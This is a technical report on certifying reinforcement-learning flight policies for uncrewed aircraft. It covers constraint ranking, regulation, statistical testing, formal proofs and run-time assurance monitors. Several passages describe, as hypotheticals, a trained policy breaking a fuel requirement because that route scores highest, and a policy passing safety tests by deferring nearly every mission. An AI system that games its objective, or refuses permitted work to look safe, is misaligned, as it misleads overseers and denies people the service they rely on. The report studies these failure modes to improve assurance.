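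*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026, over 2,500 aircraft had Autoland and this landing was still its only recorded activation in a real emergency. The landing shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test. It is very little evidence about how the system ranks constraints, because two conscious pilots were ready to take over and the system found a suitable airport. A flight with no good airport in range would be a harder test.

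### Who should set the ranking?

Piper's engineers know how much runway an M600 needs, so they are a sensible choice to set the weight given to runway length. Their expertise doesn't settle whether a drone should endanger a farmer to spare a crowd. They also work for a company with its own interests.

An experiment by Censi and colleagues with a self-driving car shows why the ranking matters. They presented the car's planner with two fake vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way, which protected the company from blame but made the impact faster.

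Censi and colleagues conclude that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities on safety and liability after public debate, with manufacturers filling in the details. Skoog similarly expects the rules of behaviour to come from a regulator or whoever else has authority where the aircraft flies. In the Aviation Week interview, Graham Warwick gave the example of a delivery drone that loads a city's rules on noise and privacy as it arrives over Tulsa.

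It seems best to divide the authority to rank constraints by subject. The regulator would rank harm to people, harm to property and the mission, and set the acceptable risk for each. The manufacturer would set the limits that depend on the aircraft, and local authorities and operators would choose among the options that meet the regulator's and manufacturer's rules. A hospital, for example, could then ask for the fastest safe route but could not change the definition of "safe".

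If no one deliberately sets priorities, an arbitrary rule may set them. In some avoidance systems, when two equally equipped aircraft meet, their identification codes determine which has priority. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) notes that this is fair only if the codes in each encounter follow a symmetric distribution, which is unlikely in practice. An aircraft with an unlucky code could keep giving way and use more fuel each time. Random priorities would be fairer, but the system would have to stop operators from cheating. The blood aircraft's operator, for example, would have a reason to claim priority on every flight.

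### Accepting risk in the military

Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, and the accompanying acquisition policy, someone with the right authority must accept each known risk before it can endanger people, equipment or the environment. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks, but a more senior programme executive officer must accept serious risks, and the service's acquisition executive must accept high risks. A representative of the users must also agree to accept serious and high risks.

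Civil developers could usefully copy this procedure, which makes a named person responsible for each hazard. But accepting hazards one at a time doesn't rank them, so the ranking needs its own approval. An official might accept a small risk of a midair collision and a small risk of leaving the permitted area without ever deciding which constraint should give way when both are about to be violated. The standard's severity scale doesn't provide the ranking either, since the loss of an expensive drone can get the same rating as a death, whereas EVAA's rules would sacrifice the drone to save the person.

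Commanders also accept different risks on different missions. In the earlier planning example, a 5% cap on every decision kept the aircraft on the ground on every stormy day. If a commander raised the cap to 10% for an urgent mission, the aircraft would fly the cautious plan on all of those days. Because changing this one setting reverses the decision, the planning tool should show the commander the resulting violation rate.

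For weapons, the 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 separately requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every action of an aircraft. This requirement mostly doesn't cover how the aircraft ranks fuel reserves, airspace limits and collision avoidance, so the ordinary safety process still governs much of its behaviour.

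### Is a new weight a new design?

An operator may want to change the ranking after the authorities have approved the aircraft. Section 21.93 of the US aviation regulations classes a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the applicant must support them with data. The rule covers physical aircraft as well as software, so the applicant has to judge a new constraint weight by its effect on airworthiness.

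The size of the change is a poor guide to its effect. In the invented EVAA example, a collision that is certain to happen has a consequence of 100. Raising the consequence of entering closed airspace from 60 to 99 would not alter which monitor takes priority, but raising it from 99 to 101 would make the aircraft stay outside the boundary and risk hitting the other aircraft. The second change would surely be major, although it is much smaller. An applicant would have to find the situations in which the new weight changes the aircraft's choice and show that each new choice is acceptable.

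Censi and colleagues prove that developers can rank two previously unranked rules in a rulebook, or add a new rule at the bottom, without reversing any existing preference between outcomes. Adding a rule higher up, or changing the weights between two rules of equal rank, may reverse some preferences. An authority could therefore review the first two kinds of change less strictly and ask for a full assessment of the others.

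Even a new rule at the bottom of the ranking can make flights more dangerous if the rules above it have thresholds. Suppose the regulator accepts a collision risk of up to one in a million per flight, and the blood aircraft's usual route has a risk of one in ten million. A city then adds a low-priority rule about noise. The quietest route has a risk of nine in ten million, which is still below the threshold, so the aircraft switches to it. The risk of a collision is now nine times as high, although the ranking and limits of the safety rules haven't changed.

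If the authority approved the threshold as a level of risk it would accept on every flight, it has no reason to object. But if it chose a loose threshold because the usual route was much safer, the approval no longer matches how the aircraft flies. Yi's World Economic Forum article proposes checking whether a permission remains valid when the software's behaviour changes, and recording the alternatives the aircraft considered and why it chose one. With those records, the authority could see that the noise rule had moved the flights closer to the limit, and could tighten the threshold.

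## What must be shown to a regulator, and why does a trade-off fit badly?

A regulator can judge a change to an aircraft's priorities only if it has approved the original ones. To get that approval, an applicant links each airworthiness rule to tests through a chain of documents. This works well for software written by people, but when the software has learned its trade-off between mission and safety, the chain breaks in several places.

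### From a rule to a test

The table follows one limit, the blood aircraft's fuel reserve, along the chain. The details are invented, and a small drone might face lighter rules.

| Step | Usual document | On the blood aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Airworthiness regulations | Each system must perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard |
| Intended function | The applicant's own description | Choose a route that leaves at least 20 minutes of fuel on landing |
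| Safety assessment | ARP4761A | Overestimating the fuel could bring the aircraft down on a town, so this failure is catastrophic |
| System requirements | ARP4754B | Two independent fuel measurements must agree before the aircraft accepts a route |
| Software requirements and code | DO-178C | The software shall reject any route that leaves less than 20 minutes of fuel |
| Tests | DO-178C | Offer a route that leaves 19 minutes and check that the software rejects it |

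The engineering standards body SAE International publishes the two ARP guidelines, and the aviation standards organisation RTCA publishes DO-178C. None of the three is law, but authorities accept them as means of compliance, and an applicant can propose another method. According to the FAA roadmap, the regulations are performance-based, so they specify the required result without prescribing the technology.

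In the safety assessment, engineers ask what would happen if each function stopped working or gave a wrong answer, and how often that could occur. Suppose each fuel measurement reads too high once in 100,000 flight hours. If the two fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in ten billion hours:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

That meets the limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure. Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't calculate a failure rate for it in the same way. They give it a development assurance level instead, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence.

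Under DO-178C, developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and all the code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code they can't trace, because it might do something nobody asked for. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If the software rejects routes for low fuel or for storms, one test needs low fuel in clear weather and another needs a storm with plenty of fuel.

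*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software certified under this standard. That record doesn't cover mistakes in the requirements, and the chain shows only that software matches its requirements. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX did what its requirements described, but those requirements let a single faulty sensor trigger repeated nose-down commands.

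### A reward is not a requirement

Now suppose the designers replace the route-checking code with a trained policy. The reward gives 100 points for a delivery and deducts 1 point for each minute of lateness and half a point for each minute missing from the fuel reserve. An engineer can trace the fuel requirement to the half-point deduction, but the reward is used only in training. The aircraft carries the trained neural network, which has perhaps 50,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody can identify which of them protect the fuel reserve or trace a particular number back to a requirement.

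The usual checks on code don't help much either. The code that runs a neural network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, and almost any input will execute nearly all of it. A developer could report excellent test coverage from a handful of tests and still know very little about how the aircraft behaves.

A worse problem is that the best policy for this reward breaches the fuel requirement. If the storm and the closed airspace are off limits, the detour scores 100 − 7 − 3.5 = 89.5 points and turning back scores zero, so the best policy takes the detour and lands with 13 minutes of fuel instead of the required 20. In ordinary software this would be a bug, but here training has correctly found the policy that scores highest. The engineer who traced the requirement to the deduction has shown only that breaking it is penalized.

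In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that it may be hard to fully describe a learned system's behaviour by breaking requirements down step by step. According to the FAA roadmap, conventional methods depend on designers being able to explain every aspect of a design, which they can't easily do for AI.

### What is the right answer in a storm?

A test needs an expected result. A route that leaves 19 minutes of fuel should be rejected, but the right action in the storm depends on the wind, the fuel, the patient, the state of the landing pad and whether the way home is still clear. Eight such factors at five levels each give 390,625 combinations, and somebody would have to decide the right action for each.

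Engineers could write a simple rule, such as turning back whenever a storm crosses the route. The rule would be easy to test, but it would be wrong whenever the storm had also closed in behind the aircraft.

However, authorities have approved systems that make trade-offs, such as Garmin Autoland. People set Autoland's weights, the software chooses from a list of airports, and an engineer can calculate why one airport ranked above another. A trained policy has no comparable calculation to inspect, so the difficulty comes more from learning the trade-off than from the trade-off itself.

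An applicant could avoid specifying the right action by setting a requirement for the outcome, for example that no more than one flight in 100,000 lands below the reserve. Engineers can test this in simulation. But the result will depend on how often storms occur in the simulator, and a failed test won't identify which decision needs changing.

### Harm with nothing broken

The ordinary safety assessment looks mainly for failures. If the policy flies the blood aircraft into a storm because that route scored highest, the sensors, computer and software may all be working as designed, and an engineer looking only for broken parts would find none. Khlaaf's distinction between meeting requirements and being safe applies here.

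One solution is to treat "chooses a dangerous route" as a failure, whatever the cause, and give it a severity and an allowed probability. The severity is easy enough to estimate. The probability is harder, because it depends on where the aircraft flies. Suppose the policy makes a fatal choice in one out of every 1,000 storms that cut off its way home, and it meets such a storm once in 10,000 flight hours:

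1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000 per flight hour

That is a hundred times the allowed rate for a catastrophic failure. If the operator moves the aircraft to a region with twice as many of these storms, the failure rate doubles, even though the software is the same. Weather affects hardware too, but the failure rate of a fuel gauge usually depends much less on the route.

EASA's proposed AI rules would require applicants to consider hazards specific to AI as well as traditional failures, according to the regulatory team at the training company CAE in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA told Halldale that the proposals address unintended behaviour and what a system does with data from outside its intended conditions. These are the right subjects, but an applicant must still find the dangerous choices before assessing them.

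### A limit that must hold everywhere

EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions that an AI system is built to handle. For the blood aircraft, the domain might include winds of up to 15 metres per second and temperatures above freezing. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), applicants must provide evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each.

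Dividing each condition, such as wind or fuel, into ten bands gives 100 boxes for two conditions and a million for six. Training a policy to maximise an average reward does not ensure that it behaves well in all of them. If it broke a limit on every flight in one box out of a hundred and never elsewhere, its violation rate would be 1% on flights spread evenly over the boxes. It would meet a 5% cap on the average but fail EASA's requirement.

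On the military mission planner, one policy trained with CPO met its cap overall but far exceeded it in one scenario. More testing would help find such cases, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour across a large range of inputs.

A deliberate trade-off makes the requirement even harder to meet. If the designers want the aircraft to use some of its reserve when every alternative is more dangerous, doing so would look like a violation of a rule that requires at least 20 minutes of fuel. The designers would have to write the exception into the requirement, with its own conditions and a lower limit. Otherwise, a tester can't distinguish a sensible exception from an error.

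### Passing by staying on the ground

An aircraft that never takes off will pass almost any flight safety test. Civil authorities exist to promote safe flight, and whether the hospital gets its blood is mostly a matter for the hospital and the operator. The authority checks that each system performs its intended function, but the applicant writes the description of that function. If the applicant describes it as "keep the aircraft within its limits", a policy that defers every mission fully meets that description.

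Suppose the blood aircraft's policy defers 900 of 1,000 test missions and flies the other 100 without a violation, and the authority approves it. The hospital then complains that deliveries arrive only on calm days, so the operator asks for a looser limit. Under that limit, the aircraft will fly many of the missions it used to defer, but the test record contains no flights in those conditions. In the earlier planning example, a looser cap sent the aircraft out on every stormy day.

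The operator may have a good reason for wanting to relax the limit, since patients may die in surgery if the service delivers on only one day in ten. But this pressure was predictable from the first set of tests. An applicant could address it early by including a minimum mission performance in the intended function, such as delivering on 90% of days with winds below a stated speed. The authority would then approve a limit that the operator has a realistic chance of keeping to.

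### What EASA has proposed

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with limited or no human intervention in real time. The blood aircraft chooses its own route with nobody on board, so it would probably be Level 3 unless a remote pilot supervised its decisions.

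EASA's concept papers set out the evidence it expects at each level. They aren't binding, but EASA reported in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are project-specific requirements for new features that the general rules don't cover. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from written facts and rules. The consultation on the draft closed on 12 August.

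*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, explains how EASA would make up for the lack of traceability. The applicant can't connect each output to a requirement, so it uses the operational domain as a "proxy" and shows that the system was operating within its declared conditions and had learned from suitable data or scenarios. The traditional development process is a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, which makes the process a W.

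This fits some kinds of machine learning better than others. In supervised learning, a network learns from examples labelled with correct answers, and an inspector can examine the examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data by acting in a simulator, so its choices affect what data it collects. For example, a policy that learns early to defer in storms will collect very little data about flying in them. An inspector would therefore have to examine the simulator, the reward and the record of what the policy tried.

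Two other ideas in the draft directly concern the balance between mission and safety. Under "delegated oversight", an independent system replaces a human overseer, playing a role similar to the monitor in a run-time assurance design. Under "net safety benefit", an AI system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. The blood aircraft might not qualify, because it mainly benefits a patient in hospital rather than flight safety.

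The binding rules are further behind. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers Levels 1 and 2, and only supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without being given correct answers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. EASA confirmed to Halldale that it was deliberately limiting how critical AI systems can be at first.

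The blood aircraft could therefore fall outside the proposal because of its level of authority, its training method or the harm it could do.

Comments on the proposal closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to areas such as airworthiness and flight operations. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect Level 2 or remotely supervised Level 3 systems to be approved before 2035. That date may be too cautious, because EASA has already drafted guidance for Level 3.

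### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA has taken a different approach. The first principle in its roadmap is to use existing requirements and methods for AI unless they prove inadequate, and another is to start with lower-risk uses. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI from learning AI regardless of the training method, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen counts as learned AI, like any other fixed network.

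The roadmap is a plan, not a rule, and in it the FAA acknowledges that industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. Developers have to work out methods for their own systems and agree them with the FAA. This gives them flexibility, but the FAA recognises that uncertainty about which methods it will accept discourages companies from using AI.

In June 2026, the FAA and EASA announced regular leadership reviews to track certification routes and flight-deck automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026). Coordination matters because a manufacturer may have to demonstrate compliance twice if the two authorities accept different evidence for the same policy.

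Both authorities are looking to an industry standard to supply the missing method. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first task was to find out why existing standards can't be used reliably for AI, and it published its findings in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The new standard will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

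The standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. An applicant with a trained policy may therefore get a new standard within weeks and still not have one that fits reinforcement learning. Researchers have started on the problem. For example, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts a method for arguing that machine learning is safe.

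Publication won't settle the matter by itself, because the standard becomes a means of compliance only when an authority accepts it.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Those requirements cover risk management, data, technical documents, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to them.

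The Act defines AI broadly, as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A policy trained by reinforcement learning fits that definition, although EASA's first proposal leaves such policies out. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

Human oversight is the most important requirement for the blood aircraft. A remote operator might have only seconds to judge a route change, and EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself. The requirements don't specify how to weigh fuel against a late delivery, so an operator could choose a bad balance and still keep excellent records of it.

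### Military airworthiness

A military buyer's contract sets mission requirements, which might include reaching the target area on a given share of missions. Testers check these requirements as well as safety. A policy that deferred almost everything, as ASCPO did in the planning tests, would fail to meet them even with a perfect safety record.

The airworthiness assessment covers safety. The main US reference is MIL-HDBK-516C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, a 2014 Defense Department handbook that applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It lists criteria for structures, flight controls, software and other subjects, with a standard and a method of compliance for each. Each programme selects the criteria that fit its aircraft and adapts them. The handbook defines an airworthy aircraft as one that can safely begin, sustain and end a flight within its approved usage and limits.

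Military programmes therefore have a place to record requirements for both mission success and safety, which civil certification mostly lacks. But the two sets of requirements are in different documents, which different people may approve. Suppose the contract requires success on 80% of missions and the airworthiness criteria limit aircraft losses. A developer could pass both sets of tests by using a riskier setting for the mission tests and a more cautious one for the safety tests. The buyer needs both results from the same policy with the same settings.

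A requirement for mission performance also creates pressure to reduce safety margins. A team that has reached 75% with a deadline approaching may cut the margins to gain the missing 5%. The official who accepts the remaining risk should see the mission results from before and after any such change.

The handbook predates the current generation of learned policies and has no criteria specific to reinforcement learning. The AI flights of the X-62A don't provide any either, because their safety depended on the safety trips and the pilot on board, not on proof that the policies were sound.

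The documents differ in legal force as well as in what they cover.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Not covered |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Covered |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Planned for later |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | Included as learned AI if frozen |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft standard | Separate gap report due in June 2027 |
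| EU AI Act | Law, applied through aviation rules | Within the definition of AI |
| MIL-HDBK-516C | Handbook, adapted for each programme | No specific criteria |

### Are new rules needed?

Some people in aviation think the existing rules are enough, because they apply to any technology and already require a system to perform its function without unacceptable hazards. If engineers freeze the policy, the aircraft in service flies with the software they tested. If they also put a verified monitor around the policy, as in ASTM's run-time assurance standard, the monitor can go through the whole chain of proof while the policy does not. The fuel reserve then becomes an ordinary requirement again, with traceable code and tests.

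The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also wants to keep the existing standards, but for a different reason. It told Halldale that AI must meet the same standards as any other system, and that calling a system AI doesn't justify less control or understanding of it. By its reasoning, an opaque neural network that can't meet the standards shouldn't be used for safety-critical tasks. The association also wants people to remain the only decision-makers, which would rule out the blood aircraft.

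Others argue that the methods have to change. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) concludes that DO-178C is not adaptable enough to certify machine learning systems that depend on data and keep evolving. Freezing a policy stops it evolving, but its behaviour still comes from training, so the links between requirements and behaviour are still missing. Yi goes further in an article for the World Economic Forum, arguing that certifying the machine is not enough and that the rules must also define its authority to make decisions such as changing route.

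Hardly anyone proposes to drop the rule that a system must work and be safe. These positions differ mainly on what should count as proof. The answer depends largely on whether a monitor can keep the aircraft safe without help from the policy.

On many flights, a monitor can enforce the safety limits. It can calculate whether the aircraft carrying blood still has enough fuel to reach a landing site, and can turn the aircraft away from closed airspace. Engineers can write into the monitor's code which of these two limits takes priority if they conflict, and an inspector can check that ranking by reading the code. The policy then decides only how to carry out the mission within the limits, and existing rules, combined with a standard such as ASTM's, look sufficient.

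They look insufficient once the aircraft's safety depends on the policy choosing well. With storms ahead and behind, the monitor may have no safe manoeuvre to fall back on, and the outcome depends on which gap in the weather the policy selects. An authority would need evidence about the trained policy itself, which DO-178C gives it no good way to get. The operator could avoid the problem by keeping the aircraft on the ground whenever a second storm might form, but it would then deliver less blood.

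## What evidence can show compliance?

The most direct way to get evidence about a trained policy is to test it many times and count the violations.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a policy breaks a safety constraint on exactly 5% of flights. It has a 95% chance of completing one test flight without a violation. If the flights are independent, its chance of completing 58 or 59 of them is:

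0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

A policy with a violation rate of 5% or more would complete 59 flights without a violation less than one time in 20. If a policy does complete them, testers can say with 95% confidence that its violation rate is at most 5%. Fifty-eight such flights are not quite enough to support that claim.

For rarer violations, a good approximation is:

clean trials needed = 3 ÷ highest acceptable rate

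The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, because the testers accept a one-in-20 chance of passing a policy exactly at the limit. For one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the formula gives three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, so nobody can show such a low rate by flying. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) gives an even larger figure of hundreds of billions of hours, but the study it cites is about miles driven by cars.

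The arithmetic also holds only if the policy stays the same and the test conditions match those in service. If engineers retrain the policy after flight 40, the count starts again from zero.

### When some tests fail

Most long test campaigns include a few violations. Testers can then calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest violation rate that the results leave plausible. For k violations in n trials, it is the rate p that satisfies:

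probability of k or fewer violations in n trials, if the true rate is p = 0.05

Bagci and colleagues used this bound to check their mission planners against the 5% cap, with 200 test missions in each scenario. The table shows what the formula gives for 200 missions.

| Violations in 200 missions | Observed rate | Upper bound | Meets a 5% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% | Yes |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5% | Yes |
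| 5 | 2.5% | 5.2% | No |
| 10 | 5% | 8.3% | No |

In a 200-mission test, a policy passes with four violations and fails with five, although five is only half the cap. This margin guards against a lucky result, but it also favours cautious policies. A policy with a true violation rate of 3% meets the cap but would pass only about 28% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% would pass about 95% of the time. A developer who can run only 200 missions therefore needs a policy much safer than the rule requires, which will often mean more deferrals. With 2,000 missions, the 3% policy would almost always pass, so extra testing can improve mission performance without loosening the limit.

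Repeated testing can also let a bad policy through. If the true rate is just over 5%, the policy has about a 2.6% chance of passing a 200-mission test. If the developer runs the test up to ten times, with new missions each time, and stops at the first pass, the chance of passing rises to almost one in four, so the authority should ask how many attempts the developer made.

Pooling the scenarios can hide a dangerous one. The CPO policy that broke constraints in only one of five scenarios had 34 violations in 1,000 missions. The upper bound on its pooled violation rate is about 4.5%, which meets the cap, but the bound for the scenario where the violations happened is about 22%. Testers need to report each scenario separately and define the scenarios before they see the results. Otherwise, they could merge a scenario that has many violations with one that has few.

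Reporting results separately for each box multiplies the number of trials needed. The earlier example with six flight conditions had a million boxes, so 59 clean trials in each would total 59 million. That many may be possible in a fast simulator, but not in the air.

The same arithmetic applies to the mission. To show with 95% confidence that the blood aircraft delivers on at least 90% of suitable days, testers could require it to deliver on 29 suitable days in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. This test would rule out a policy that always stood down, which would fail on the first day.

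### Simulating rare encounters

Simulation saves time by starting each test in a dangerous situation. The collision rate is the product of two numbers:

collisions per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × probability of a collision in each

Suppose the blood aircraft has one dangerous encounter every 100,000 hours, and the designers want at most one collision in a billion hours. The collision avoidance system may then fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. Engineers can show this with about 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure, instead of three billion flight hours, provided the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

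For systems such as ACAS X, engineers build statistical models of how aircraft meet, draw large numbers of encounters from those models and simulate each one. They can count near collisions and alerts in the same runs, so the results measure both safety and disruption to the mission.

Simulation results depend heavily on how the simulated pilots behave. Conventional simulations often give a lower risk of near collision than simulations that vary sensor errors and pilot responses, and they underestimate the risk more for ACAS X than for TCAS. Whether pilots respond also affects the risk more than which of the two systems they use. A developer could therefore report a very low collision rate mostly because its simulated pilots were attentive.

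### Proving that an instruction is safe

A proof can cover every encounter that fits its assumptions, including those a simulator never samples. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used proofs to examine ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. The central table in ACAS X divides possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many to verify directly, so the researchers worked out separately where each instruction to the pilot is safe and then compared the results with the table.

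Take an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The proof uses the lowest path that an obedient pilot could fly. The instruction is safe against an intruder that would pass below if, at every later moment, at least one of these is true:

horizontal distance between the aircraft > 500 feet

lowest possible height above the intruder > 100 feet

The model assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and then accelerates upwards at at least a quarter of normal gravity. In a simple head-on case, both aircraft are level at the same height until the pilot responds. Climbing 100 feet then takes about 5.6 seconds, so the instruction must come at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. If it came 10.6 seconds before but the pilot took eight seconds to respond, the pilot's aircraft would have climbed less than 30 feet by the time the two were that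 close, and the proof would not apply.

Jeannin and colleagues checked their proofs with a computer program, KeYmaera X. Some instructions are safe only if ACAS X can strengthen or reverse them later, so the team also proved when such a correction would still work. They then checked the table's instruction in each of the 648 billion situations for which it stores scores. The check took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

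In some situations, the instruction in the table conflicted with the safety theorem. Such a conflict may be harmless, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. It may also be deliberate, since the designers of ACAS X accept some risk to avoid interrupting pilots too often. But unlike an average collision rate, these conflicts give an authority specific cases to raise with the designers, who can then fix the table or justify the risk.

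Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. It covered the stored points but not the values that ACAS X calculates between them, and it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. It also applied only to the version of ACAS X current in 2016.

The proofs assumed that the intruder kept a constant speed and direction. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) instead models the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently, which is closer to real traffic.

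Engineers also have to update proofs when they rewrite part of a system. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) returns to the ACAS X theorem and shows that its proof is easy to adapt from one mathematical description of the safe region to an equivalent one. This would help with changes that don't affect the system's behaviour. A new penalty for alerts does affect it, so engineers would have to compare the new table with the safe regions again.

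For the blood aircraft, a similar proof could show that turning away keeps it out of closed airspace from any starting position in a defined region. The proof couldn't show that turning away was the right choice when the alternative was to land using reserve fuel.

### Searching for hazards before the flight

Tests and proofs cover only the dangers that engineers have thought to include. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps engineers find others, including those that arise when every part works as designed. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, then ask what would happen if each command were wrong, missing, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.

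*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, while a run-time assurance system would keep the neural network's aircraft clear of the lead and inside a geofence. The test aircraft would be the X-62A or a modified Learjet, with a safety pilot on board and the usual safety trips.

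The analysis starts with five accidents that the test team would find unacceptable: harm to people, damage on the ground, loss of or damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission. Hobbs and colleagues include mission failure partly because a failed test means another flight, which exposes the pilots to more risk.

A hazard analysis that treats mission failure as an accident must also cover unnecessary caution. The table lists four of the unsafe actions that Hobbs and colleagues identified, each with a possible cause and the resulting requirement.

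| Source | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Commands a manoeuvre that would break a constraint or set off a safety trip | Training ignored the constraints | Train with penalties for these limits, with run-time assurance running, or both |
| Run-time assurance | Sends no command when one is needed | No safe command exists | Alert the pilot |
| Safety trips | Give control to the pilot while the aircraft is within its limits | Sensor noise near a limit | Train the network to stay within the limits despite noise |
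| Safety pilot | Takes over too early and ends a safe test | Pilot doesn't know the limits well | Brief the pilot on the limits before every test |

The last two rows describe interventions that stop a safe flight. An ordinary list of safety failures could easily omit them.

The analysis also exposed gaps in the design. Someone could switch on the system when the aircraft was already too close to the geofence to turn away, so Hobbs and colleagues added a check before each test. They also added several signals to show the crew what the network and the run-time assurance system were doing.

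Some dangers didn't fit a hard limit. Crossing the lead aircraft's jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can cause a loss of control. Hobbs and colleagues call such conditions soft safety constraints. The network would learn to follow them in training, but the run-time assurance system would not enforce them, so the safety pilot would have to judge each breach. An uncrewed aircraft would need another way to judge breaches.

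STPA identifies the mistakes the designers must control, but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Hobbs and colleagues require the run-time assurance system to activate only when necessary, and leave the acceptable rates of missed threats and false alarms to the design process. Those two rates largely determine the balance between mission objectives and safety. The analysis therefore gives an authority good evidence that the designers looked for both kinds of error, but no evidence that the finished system makes them rarely enough.

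### Turning evidence into an argument

An applicant still has to explain how all this evidence supports approval, and can do so with an assurance case, which breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Rowanhill and colleagues built one for a neural-network controller with run-time assurance and used it to address the US military's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C.

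The handbook's usual reasoning is:

verified controller + verified aircraft → safe aircraft

This fails for a neural network that nobody can fully verify. Run-time assurance changes it to:

fewer verified controller properties + verified run-time assurance + fewer verified aircraft properties → safe aircraft

Rowanhill and colleagues reviewed sections 14 and 15 of the handbook, which cover system safety and software. They kept the normal method of compliance where it was practical, but found two criteria that needed an argument instead.

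| Criterion | Problem with a neural network | Result of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3, evaluate software to eliminate hazardous events | Engineers can't check every command it might give | Partly met, for hazards that the run-time assurance constraints prevent |
| 15.2.3, plan how to verify the integrated system's functions | Engineers can't fully verify the control function | Met, with no limitation listed |

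The argument relies on a filter that checks every command from the network before it reaches the aircraft and replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. The applicant must show that the filter works fast enough, that its model of the aircraft is accurate, that the mathematics correctly expresses each constraint, and that the filter can satisfy all the constraints together. The last claim would fail if the blood aircraft were caught between an oncoming aircraft and closed airspace.

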